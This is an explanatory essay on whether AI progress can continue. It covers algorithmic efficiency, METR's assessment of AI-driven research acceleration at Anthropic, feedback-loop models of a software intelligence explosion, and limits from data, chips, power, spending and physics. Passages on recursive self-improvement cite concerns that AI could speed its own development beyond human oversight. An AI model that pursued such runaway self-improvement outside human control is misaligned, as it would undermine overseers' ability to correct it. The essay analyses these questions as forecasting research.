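Researchers measure an improvement in method by how much compute the old method would have needed to get the same result. If it would have needed three times as much, the new method is three times as efficient. Multiplying a model's compute by its efficiency gives its "effective compute", which combines the gains from more compute and better methods.

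The best-known estimate comes from Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They fitted a scaling law to models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given loss, or prediction error, halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That interval implies that efficiency grew between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold a year. If compute grows fourfold a year, better algorithms account for 30% to 55% of the growth in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. The estimate covers only prediction error, so it leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning.

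A more basic difficulty is that compute and methods can each make the other more valuable. Suppose a model's score depends on both as follows:

| | Little compute | Much compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old method | 40 | 60 |
| New method | 50 | 90 |

The total gain is 50 points. If the developer adds compute first, compute brings 20 points and the new method brings 30. If the developer adds the new method first, it brings 10 points and compute brings 40. Researchers can average the two orders, which gives compute 30 points and the method 20, but the average is a convention.

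The gain from a better algorithm can depend on how much compute a developer has. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. The smaller innovations they considered together explained less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the gain they could explain came from the switch from LSTMs to transformers, and the advantage of transformers grew with compute. A developer with little compute would therefore have gained much less from switching, and one who kept LSTMs would have wasted much of any extra compute.

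Scaling and better algorithms each deserve some of the credit for gains attributed to the other. The strongest case for gains without a near limit relies on new methods and on AI that helps to find them, and it doesn't depend on separating the effects of scaling from those of algorithms.

### METR's study of Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is speeding up its own development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. According to the passages Zvi quotes, they interviewed about 15 employees and saw test scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and internal surveys.

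METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Part of the evidence is that growth in Anthropic's capability index had sped up by a factor of 1.9.

The 1.9 figure depends on several analytical choices. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Zvi notes that the public models alone could be read as showing one jump, at Claude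 Mythos, with no lasting change in pace. The unreleased models make that reading hard to defend.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but growing compute could still account for part of the progress. Suppose Anthropic used to gain 10 points a year, 5 of them from growing compute, and now gains 20. If compute still grows at the same rate and brings 5 points, it explains a quarter of the progress but none of the acceleration.

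METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the old rate of progress was 1 and the new rate is 2, Anthropic's rate would be about 1.2 without AI's help. METR considers the 80% very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Part of the reasoning, Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, is that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but none of them explains why it lasted.

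More direct evidence of AI's contribution is hard to interpret. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR gave these polls little weight because people answered quickly and because individual speed isn't the same as the company's speed. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* cites an earlier METR study in which software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI had helped them. Anthropic also reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) estimates that this implies a researcher's output has more than doubled, if the code is as good and as concise as before, but he notes that some of his colleagues disagree.

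Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Most of the reasons behind the 80% figure are in the missing evidence, so readers have to trust METR more on the cause of the acceleration than on the acceleration itself.

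METR also says its main estimate could overstate the acceleration, either because the index mostly covers tasks whose answers are easy to check or because Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. The estimate could also be too low, since some growth rates seem to have risen again recently. METR saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, compute or data would block progress within 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study and it has little confidence in that finding.

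### What OpenAI's agents can do

OpenAI has published more detail about the research tasks that its staff give to AI agents. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company estimated that agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied widely with the type of work:

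| Task | Completed without help |
| --- | --- |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models | 25% |

The second and fourth figures come from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

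OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If half the delegated tasks are monitoring and half are writing code for running models, the overall success rate is 52%. If researchers learn to delegate three monitoring tasks for every coding task, the rate rises to about 66% without any improvement in the agents. Changes in delegation could also lower the success rate, because people tend to give harder work to an agent that has earned their trust.

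These rates don't translate directly into faster research. If agents did 80% of a project instantly and people did the other 20% at their old speed, the project would take a fifth of the time, and even better agents wouldn't shorten it further. At OpenAI, people still come up with most of the important ideas. Researchers credited people with all the core ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). For GPT-6.2 Astra, though, some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights.

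OpenAI's overall progress also looks less dramatic than Anthropic's. OpenAI's frontier has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the Epoch index. That is only 17% higher than Epoch AI's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024, although the two figures cover different periods and may not include the same models.

The agents themselves use a lot of compute. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, up 62% in a month. A company with more chips can therefore use them to find better methods as well as to train bigger models. Compute can keep producing gains this way, but this isn't the way premise 2 describes, because the training method also changes.

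### The standard model of the feedback loop

Economists' models of research give a way to ask whether such a loop would speed up or fade. Suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Let R be the total research done so far, and let A be software efficiency, meaning how much a given amount of compute can achieve. The model has two assumptions:

- Efficiency grows as A = R^r, where r measures the returns to research.
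- The speed of research is proportional to A, because more efficient software is like having more AI researchers on the same chips.

Each doubling of R takes twice as much new research as the one before. Meanwhile, efficiency has risen by a factor of 2^r, so research goes 2^r times as fast. The doubling therefore takes 2/2^r, or 2^(1−r), times as long as the previous one. That ratio is about 0.87 if r is 1.2 and 1.15 if r is 0.8. If the first doubling takes a year, the later ones take:

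| Doubling of research | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 13.8 months | 12 months | 10.4 months |
| 5th | 20.9 months | 12 months | 6.9 months |
| 10th | 3.5 years | 12 months | 3.4 months |
| 20th | 13.9 years | 12 months | 26 days |

Efficiency has no ceiling in any of these columns, although people often treat r = 1 as the line between unlimited progress and stagnation. With r = 0.8, efficiency eventually grows as the fourth power of time and exceeds any fixed level. The value of r determines whether the loop accelerates.

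### Estimates of r

If research and efficiency both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research. Suppose efficiency triples each year while research grows 2.5-fold. Then r is ln 3/ln 2.5, or about 1.2. But if research also includes the compute used for experiments, and by that measure grows fourfold each year, r is ln 3/ln 4, or about 0.8. Whether r is above or below 1 can therefore depend on what counts as research.

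In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson concluded that the historical evidence leaves room for a loop strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Later that year, in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range for r from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. Each doubling takes about 50% longer than the last at the low end of that range, and about a sixth as long as the last at the high end. The range is too wide to show whether progress would accelerate, and r may also fall over time as researchers use up the easier ideas.

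### Whether experiments hold research back

The second assumption in the model is at least as doubtful. Researchers learn which ideas work by training models, and faster thinking doesn't give them more chips to train on. O'Shei (2026) argues in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* that engineers helped by AI can prepare experiments in hours instead of days, but then have to wait for time on a cluster.

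Limited compute for experiments can change the model's result substantially. Suppose that this compute is fixed and matters as much as research labour, so that research speed grows only with the square root of efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1−r/2) times as long as the last. With r = 1.2, the ratio is 1.32 instead of 0.87, so the loop slows down. It accelerates only if r is above 2.

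Eth and Davidson reply that researchers can work around the shortage, because better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs and researchers can test many ideas on small models. Testing on small models helps only if the results carry over to large ones. Gundlach and colleagues found that the most important advance in the period they studied helped much more at large scale, so researchers who tested only small models could have underrated it.

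The evidence from the companies is inconclusive. OpenAI said in September that compute could become a tighter constraint as other bottlenecks ease, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August, but the researchers had gained both better agents and more compute, so the record doesn't show which of the two had been limiting them.

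### Naam's case against runaway growth

The futurist Ramez Naam accepts that AI helps to improve AI but thinks the feedback is much too weak to cause runaway progress. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

If a loop has strength 1 when every improvement leads to another of the same size, a loop that is 5 to 10 times too weak has a strength of 0.1 to 0.2. When people improve AI by 100 units, the better AI adds 10 to 20 more, those add another 1 to 4, and so on, for a total of between 111 and 125. AI's help would be worth having, but progress would still depend on human effort and chips.

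Naam argues that keeping up the present pace of progress already takes exponentially more resources, because each advance is harder than the last. If so, better AI may be needed just to keep progress from slowing. He argued in September that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. He admits that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

METR's study, published six weeks later, is the best evidence against him, though it wasn't a reply to his article. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the study, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from it. She argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

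A doubled pace could be the first of many doublings or a single step that came from giving every researcher a good assistant. METR's headline estimate can't distinguish these possibilities because it only compares the pace before October 2025 with the pace since. A second doubling that arrived sooner than the first would be evidence of compounding.

Naam and METR also used different evidence. In his November follow-up, Naam relied on AI's performance on real work inside OpenAI and Google, and used little data from Anthropic because it had released less. METR's benchmark evidence came from Anthropic and covered tasks with clear answers. Both could be right if AI is improving twice as fast at well-specified tasks and much more slowly at messy ones. The remaining question would then be how much of AI research is messy. OpenAI's researchers still supply most of the ideas themselves, which gives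 Naam some support on that point.

### What an infinite value means

A naive extrapolation can reach superintelligence within a year because infinitely many steps can fit into a finite time. Suppose that Anthropic has just made two years' worth of progress in one year, that the next two years' worth takes six months, the next takes three months, and so on. All the remaining steps together take one more year. The standard model also fits infinitely many steps into a finite time whenever r is above 1. If r = 1.2 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year, each doubling is faster than the last and efficiency becomes infinite after 7.7 years.

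The model's assumptions stop making sense long before that date, so the date isn't a forecast. By the 50th doubling, the total amount of research would double in about ten hours, which is too short for a large training run. Efficiency would have risen by a factor of about 10^18, so a model that now takes 10^26 FLOP to train would take about 10^8, too few to perform one operation on each parameter of a billion-parameter model. At some earlier point, r must fall or research must stop speeding up with efficiency, even before any physical limit on chips or power applies. The model has no term for either change, so it can't show whether the change comes after 3 doublings, which would be a brief speedup, or after 30, which would transform the field.

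In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to estimates of world population over two thousand years. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, when the actual population was a little over eight billion. The formula had described the past well, but within about a decade of its publication, population growth began to slow because people chose to have fewer children, which the formula did not account for.

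## Data, chips, power and physical limits

Premise 3, that compute can keep growing, could be false even if transformers had no ceiling and every scaling law held forever. A larger training run needs more text, chips, electricity and money, all of which are limited.

### How much text there is

The standard estimate of the text supply comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022; updated 2024). The paper multiplies the number of pages in Google's index (about 250 billion) by the average plain text per page (about 7,000 bytes) and counts one token for every 4 bytes. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, it estimates that the indexed web contains 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% confidence interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

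Much of this text is too low in quality to train on, but developers can train on the rest more than once. Adjusting for both, Epoch AI's summary of the update, *Will we run out of data?*, puts the usable supply at about 300 trillion tokens (90% interval 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion).

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the supply of web text grows by 3% a year, while the compute used for pretraining grows fourfold each year. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' recipe, four times the compute requires twice the text.

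Villalobos and colleagues predicted that the largest training sets would match the usable supply of text between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. This would happen about a year earlier if developers "overtrain" their models, training a smaller model on more text so that it costs less to run.

As of the end of 2026, no developer has reported using close to the full supply. The forecast assumed that training sets would grow from about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 at their historical rate of 2.4-fold a year, reaching 58 trillion by 2026. The published figures are much lower. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) lists about 15 trillion for Meta's Llama 3.3, up to 18 trillion for Qwen 2.5 and 14.8 trillion for DeepSeek V3. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports about 20 trillion for the first phase of training.

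Those are all open models. The leading companies keep their token counts secret, but these can be roughly estimated from training compute. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If all of that compute went to pretraining at 20 tokens per parameter, Grok 4 needed about 41 trillion tokens, or a seventh of the usable supply. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP, which would require only 18 trillion tokens on the same assumptions. Training on more tokens per parameter would raise both figures.

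Elon Musk was premature in saying that AI companies had exhausted all human data, a claim that OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* disputes. It also reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said the world had reached "peak data". Sutskever may be right if he meant that the supply has nearly stopped growing. If compute grew fourfold a year from the level used for Grok 4, which came out in July 2025, the text needed would reach 300 trillion tokens in mid-2028. The median forecast is still plausible only if companies go back to training much larger models.

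More text exists outside the public web. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion tokens, and that using this text would delay the shortage by about a year and a half. But using private messages would be a grave violation of privacy, and rival companies hold different parts of the supply. Villalobos and colleagues also considered paying people to write, but dismissed the idea as uneconomical. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. That probably is uneconomical, although the industry now spends more than that on data centers.

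### Repeating the same text

A widely cited 2023 study found that repeating training data does negligible harm up to about four passes, brings meaningful gains up to about 16 and stops helping at 40, according to *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026).

*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) measured the value of repeated text more directly. Suppose a model trains on 1 billion tokens for five epochs and ends up as good as a model that saw 3 billion different tokens once. The 4 billion repeated tokens helped as much as 2 billion fresh ones, so each was worth half a fresh token.

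In the experiments, a token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after four or five epochs when the model trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter.

With a fixed amount of text, more compute eventually makes the model worse. For 500 million tokens, Chai and Xiong's formula predicts the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs, or passes through the text. A single epoch would suit a model with about 20 million parameters, so repeating the text lets a developer use about 40 times as much compute before more stops helping. None of their models had more than about 2 billion parameters, so nobody knows whether the numbers hold for frontier models.

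A better recipe can extract more from the same text. Kim and colleagues gave their models only 200 million tokens and assumed unlimited compute. Under the standard recipe, the loss began to rise when they used too many epochs or parameters. They then used up to 30 times the usual weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero and discourages memorizing. The loss now fell steadily with model size:

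L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

Here N is the number of parameters in billions. The formula has a floor of 3.43, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters is within 0.04 of it. Averaging the predictions of many separately trained models lowered the floor to 3.27. The researchers' best recipe averages more models and makes each one larger, and they estimate that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match it. The floor depended on the recipe as well as the data, as did the asymptotes in reinforcement learning.

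*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) finds further gains from changes such as tuning the batch size, but warns that the best result can take a prohibitive number of training steps. Those steps must run one after another, so a developer can't finish sooner just by buying more chips.

### Synthetic text

Developers can also train on text that other models have written. The main worry is "model collapse", in which models trained this way lose the rarer parts of human writing, so each generation's text is more uniform than the last.

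*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) reports results from over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. At larger data budgets, models trained on one-third rephrased web pages and two-thirds ordinary ones reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained only on ordinary pages. Rephrased text alone was no better than ordinary web text, and textbook-style text generated from keywords was clearly worse when used alone. Kang and colleagues saw no sign of model collapse with rephrased text, but mixtures with synthetic textbooks showed some of the patterns that the theory of collapse predicts. Synthetic text also seemed to help larger models less, so its benefits may shrink as models scale.

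In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) got better results by keeping the rewriting close to the source. They gave each model about a tenth of the text that Hoffmann and colleagues' recipe calls for. A second model rephrased each document or turned it into another format, such as a question and answer. Whenever the main model stopped improving, they retrained the rewriter to produce text that the main model hadn't yet learned. This method was worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as many fresh tokens as plain repetition.

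At 1.1 billion and 2 billion parameters, the method even beat training on an equivalent amount of fresh text, though Yu and Xiong say this comparison isn't like for like. They measured the gains on nine question-answering and reasoning tests, so some of the advantage may come from practice with the format.

Rewriting helps a model learn more from a document, but it can't add facts the document lacks. In mathematics and programming, though, a computer can check new proofs and programs, and the correct ones become new training data. Villalobos and colleagues thought this approach promising but weren't sure it would extend to subjects where answers are harder to check.

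Some developers already prefer repeated and synthetic text to fresh text of lower quality. The German and English model was trained for several epochs on the best web pages and synthetic text, with large pools of medium-quality pages left out. Developers can therefore run short of good text long before they run short of text overall.

### Chips and electricity

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If both rates continued, the share of new chips needed for the largest training run would double every year, which can't go on for long.

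Longer training runs have also contributed to the growth in training compute. Epoch AI finds that their duration has grown 1.4-fold a year, but that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer who starts later can use better methods and chips. On current trends, frontier runs will reach nine months around 2027. If they then stopped getting longer and nothing else made up the difference, fivefold annual growth in compute would fall to about 3.6-fold.

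More chips also need more electricity. Data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, according to Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected they would use 1,000 TWh a year by 2030. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* puts world consumption at 28,200 TWh in 2025 and projects 33,600 TWh by 2030. On these figures, data centers' share would rise from 1.7% to 3%.

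The world can generate that much electricity, but delivering it to data centers is harder. The IEA says planned data centers in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what local grids can support, and that some will never be built. It also expects shortages of chip packaging, memory chips and power equipment to persist for years. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) reports that the chairman of SK Group, a large producer of memory chips, expects the memory shortage to last until 2030.

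The electricity projections leave room for AI compute to grow, but not as fast as training compute has grown recently. Eco-Business reports that the IEA expects electricity consumption by AI-focused data centers to triple between 2025 and 2030. If chips' energy efficiency also improves by 28% a year, its average rate from 2010 to 2024, total AI compute would grow about tenfold in those five years. At the recent pace of fourfold a year, training compute would grow about 1,000-fold. A single training run could still grow that much by taking a far larger share of total AI compute.

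### The 2024 forecast for 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated how large a training run each constraint would allow by the end of the decade.

| Constraint | Largest feasible training run (FLOP) |
| --- | --- |
| Power, with several US data centers working together | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
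| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 |

Latency limits training because each step has to wait for the one before, and larger models need more steps. Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, would probably be possible by 2030. It expected power to run short first, followed by chips, whose supply is limited by packaging and memory.

Epoch AI seems to have identified the right bottlenecks, since the IEA now names the same ones. The IEA tracks 93 purpose-built AI data centers, whose power capacity rose tenfold in two years to 17 gigawatts and should reach about 50 gigawatts when they are complete.

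Known training runs kept pace with the forecast until mid-2025 and then fell behind. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Fourfold annual growth from there gives 5 × 10^26 by July 2025, almost exactly Grok 4's figure. By December 2026 the same trend gives 3.6 × 10^27, about seven times the largest known run. A larger run may well exist, since there is little data on closed models after early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

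A hardware shortage probably doesn't explain the gap. The largest known data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, a standard Nvidia chip. At 40% of peak speed, it could complete a training run of about 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP in nine months, nearly 30 times as large as Grok 4's.

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that companies also use a great deal of compute for experiments to find better training recipes. According to the article, Grok 4 wasn't markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, perhaps because xAI lacked its rivals' improved methods. Epoch AI forecast what would be feasible, but developers may decide that the largest feasible run isn't worth its price. Epoch AI still expected scaling to continue through 2030 in *What will AI look like in 2030?*, a September 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind.

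### When spending runs into world output

The cost of training frontier models is rising 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's total spending on compute is growing faster, at fourfold a year, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts it at close to $40 billion annualized. At that pace, it would pass $1 trillion in a little over two years.

That is about what the whole industry now invests. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centers to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, or almost 1% of world output. The leading developers can still increase their compute faster than the industry by taking over chips that other companies use now. OpenAI and Anthropic had only 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they quadrupled their compute every year while the world total tripled, they would have about 80% of it within five years. After that, their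 compute could grow only as fast as the total.

Suppose this point has already arrived, AI investment is 1% of world output in 2027, and world output grows 5% a year in dollars. Compute has to grow fourfold a year. Epoch AI finds that a dollar buys 1.49 times as much compute each year, so spending would have to grow 2.7-fold a year. Even if a dollar bought twice as much compute each year, spending would have to double annually.

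| Year | Compute (2027 = 1) | Share of world output if spending doubles yearly | Share if spending grows 2.7-fold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2028 | 4 | 1.9% | 2.6% |
| 2029 | 16 | 3.6% | 6.5% |
| 2030 | 64 | 6.9% | 17% |
| 2031 | 256 | 13% | 43% |
| 2032 | 1,024 | 25% | 109% |
| 2035 | 65,536 | 173% | – |

If AI spending doubles every year, it passes a tenth of world output in 2031 and all of it in 2035. If it grows 2.7-fold a year, it passes those marks in 2030 and 2032. Starting with $100 billion instead of $1 trillion would delay these dates by only two to four years. Spending could keep growing this fast only if AI sped up the economy, and even in the slower case, world output would have to double every year to hold the share steady.

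The IEA does not expect anything close to this. It projects a further $4 trillion of investment by 2030, or about $800 billion a year over five years.

If spending stopped growing, progress would slow but not stop. With compute per dollar growing 1.49-fold a year, a constant budget would take almost six years to buy ten times the compute, compared with 20 months if compute grew fourfold a year. Halving a model's reducible loss, which takes about 49 times the compute, would take nearly ten years instead of three. This slowdown could look like an architectural ceiling even though the flat budget caused it.

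### Delays by choice

Developers can also choose to delay training. Anthropic has postponed the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, according to Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?* (2026). Amodei said that the company needed time to strengthen its security, and cited the risks that people would use more capable models for cyberattacks and that AI would speed up its own development beyond human oversight. He added that Anthropic might wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January.

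The delay is at least six weeks, and compute that grows fourfold a year rises by about 17% in that time. The delay will slow Anthropic's scaling slightly, but it isn't evidence of a limit in transformers. Amodei worries that the next model will be too capable for its safeguards, not that it will disappoint. On a graph of model releases over time, the gap could still look like a slowdown unless the delay is marked.

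### The physical limits

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

An H100 draws 700 watts and performs about 10^15 operations a second, so each operation takes 7 × 10^-13 joules. That is about 240 million times the minimum needed to erase one bit. But an operation on 16-bit numbers erases many bits in an ordinary chip, and if it erases 1,000, it uses about 240,000 times the minimum. If chips became 1.28 times as efficient each year, they would take about 50 years to close that gap. The minimum applies only to erasing, so a computer that never erased anything could in principle use less energy, but it would need more and more memory to hold its leftover results.

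Literally unbounded gains are impossible because energy and matter are finite. A computer made from a finite amount of both has a finite number of distinguishable states, which limits what it can store and how many different problems it can solve. Building more computers doesn't remove the limit. Most cosmologists think the expansion of the universe is accelerating, which leaves only a finite amount of matter within reach. These limits apply to every architecture and to human brains.

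Physical limits also leave room for far more computing. The sunlight that reaches Earth carries about 1.7 × 10^17 watts. Computers that used all of it, at Landauer's minimum and 1,000 erased bits per operation, could perform nearly 2 × 10^42 operations in a year, almost 4 quadrillion times the compute used to train Grok 4. If training compute grew fourfold each year, it would reach that level in 26 years. With today's methods and unlimited text, that increase in compute would halve the reducible loss about nine times.

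## The plateau debate by type of limit

People who argue about whether AI has reached a plateau often don't say which limit they mean, so they may use evidence about chip supplies to answer a question about the transformer architecture.

### Five claims about levelling off

"AI is levelling off" can mean any of five things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Does the architecture matter? |
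| --- | --- | --- |
| The architecture is exhausted | Transformers of every size stop at the same level, whatever their data and training, while another design passes it | Yes, by definition |
| The scaling law has bent | A larger model trained by the same method has a higher loss than the fit predicted beforehand | Possibly, but poor data or tuning can have the same effect |
| Training compute has stopped growing | Successive leading models take about the same number of FLOP to train | Hardly. Chips, power, money and company strategy matter more |
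| Each step of compute is worth less in practice | Models that differ only in compute differ less on useful work than earlier pairs did | Possibly, along with the data and the kind of work |
| The tests have saturated | A harder test separates models that the old test scores alike | No |

These claims are largely independent. A company could stop building larger models while the scaling law still held, and a test could saturate while everything else improved. An architectural limit would probably bend the scaling law or make the returns from each step of compute fall, but so would bad data. To show that the architecture is the cause, researchers would have to train a different design with the same data and compute and see it pass the level where transformers stop. The Olmo Hybrid experiment came close to such a test. The hybrid learned faster, but its loss floor was not clearly lower.

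### Ord's distinction

Toby Ord separates three things that people confuse when they ask whether scaling has stalled. Scaling laws relate a model's size, data or compute to its loss. Growth in training compute is how much more compute developers put into pretraining a frontier model each year. The value of scaling is the practical benefit of each tenfold increase.

Almost three years after the release of GPT-4, Ord thought the scaling laws might well still be holding, perhaps without even a kink in the curve. But he thought annual growth in pretraining compute had fallen from more than tenfold to less than threefold, and that each tenfold increase brought less improvement than it used to. One possible reason is that the models had already trained on all the books, so the extra text came from sources such as Reddit comments. Ord counts gains from more efficient pretraining as gains from research,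 not from scaling.

Ord pointed out that OpenAI's leading model had taken only about twice as much compute to train as the original GPT-4. OpenAI had also trained GPT-4.5 with about ten times GPT-4's compute, but soon withdrew it. xAI had used even more compute on a model that Ord ranked about fifth. These two models are only weak evidence that increasing compute now brings smaller gains, because they were competing with models trained by better methods.

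Ord concluded that larger pretraining runs were contributing roughly half as much to AI progress as they did before GPT-4, and that the decline might or might not be permanent. His figures imply a bigger drop. Threefold growth is only about half of a tenfold step on a logarithmic scale, so slower growth alone would halve the contribution even if each tenfold step were worth as much as before.

Parameter count is a poor proxy for training compute. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, finds that reported parameter counts have stayed near 1 trillion for three years while training compute has kept rising. Developers can put more compute into a model of the same size by training it on more text. The leading companies have also stopped reporting parameter counts, so the flat trend may just reflect which models are left in the data.

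### The disappointing runs of late 2024

In late 2024, Bloomberg and The Information reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were disappointed by recent large training runs. According to Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, an upcoming version of Google's Gemini had fallen short of the company's expectations, and Anthropic's largest model, Claude 3.5 Opus, was behind schedule. OpenAI's new model, Orion, improved on its predecessors, but by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.

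The research firm SemiAnalysis gave a different account. It wrote that Claude 3.5 Opus had scaled as it should, but that Anthropic had used it to generate training data for a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, instead of releasing it. Large models are expensive to run, and Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for the previous Opus, compared with $15 for Sonnet. It therefore had little reason to sell the larger model if it could transfer most of the ability to the smaller one.

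SemiAnalysis seems to have been defending the scaling law, while the newspapers were reporting on the practical value of a larger model. Both accounts can be true, and Understanding AI suspects they were. OpenAI was already charging $200 a month for its best version of o1, so customers would have paid for a dramatically better large model.

The comparison of Orion with GPT-3 and GPT-4 was also unfair. Each earlier GPT release had used roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before, while Orion, which OpenAI later released as GPT-4.5, used only about ten times as much as GPT-4. On a logarithmic curve, each tenfold increase in compute brings the same improvement, so Orion should have brought about half the improvement of an earlier release even if scaling still worked as well as before.

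So the reports were modest evidence that each step of scaling brought smaller practical gains, but not that the architecture had reached its limit, since none of the companies had shown another design doing better with the same resources.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

The reception of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 seemed to confirm the reports. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered the model worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a result that would have been "a big disaster" from OpenAI's point of view.

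GPT-4.5 was better than its reputation, since it beat GPT-4o on both pretraining loss and Anthropic's capability index. The extra compute improved the model, but reasoning models brought larger gains. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what loss the company predicted for GPT-4.5, so outsiders can't tell whether the scaling law held.

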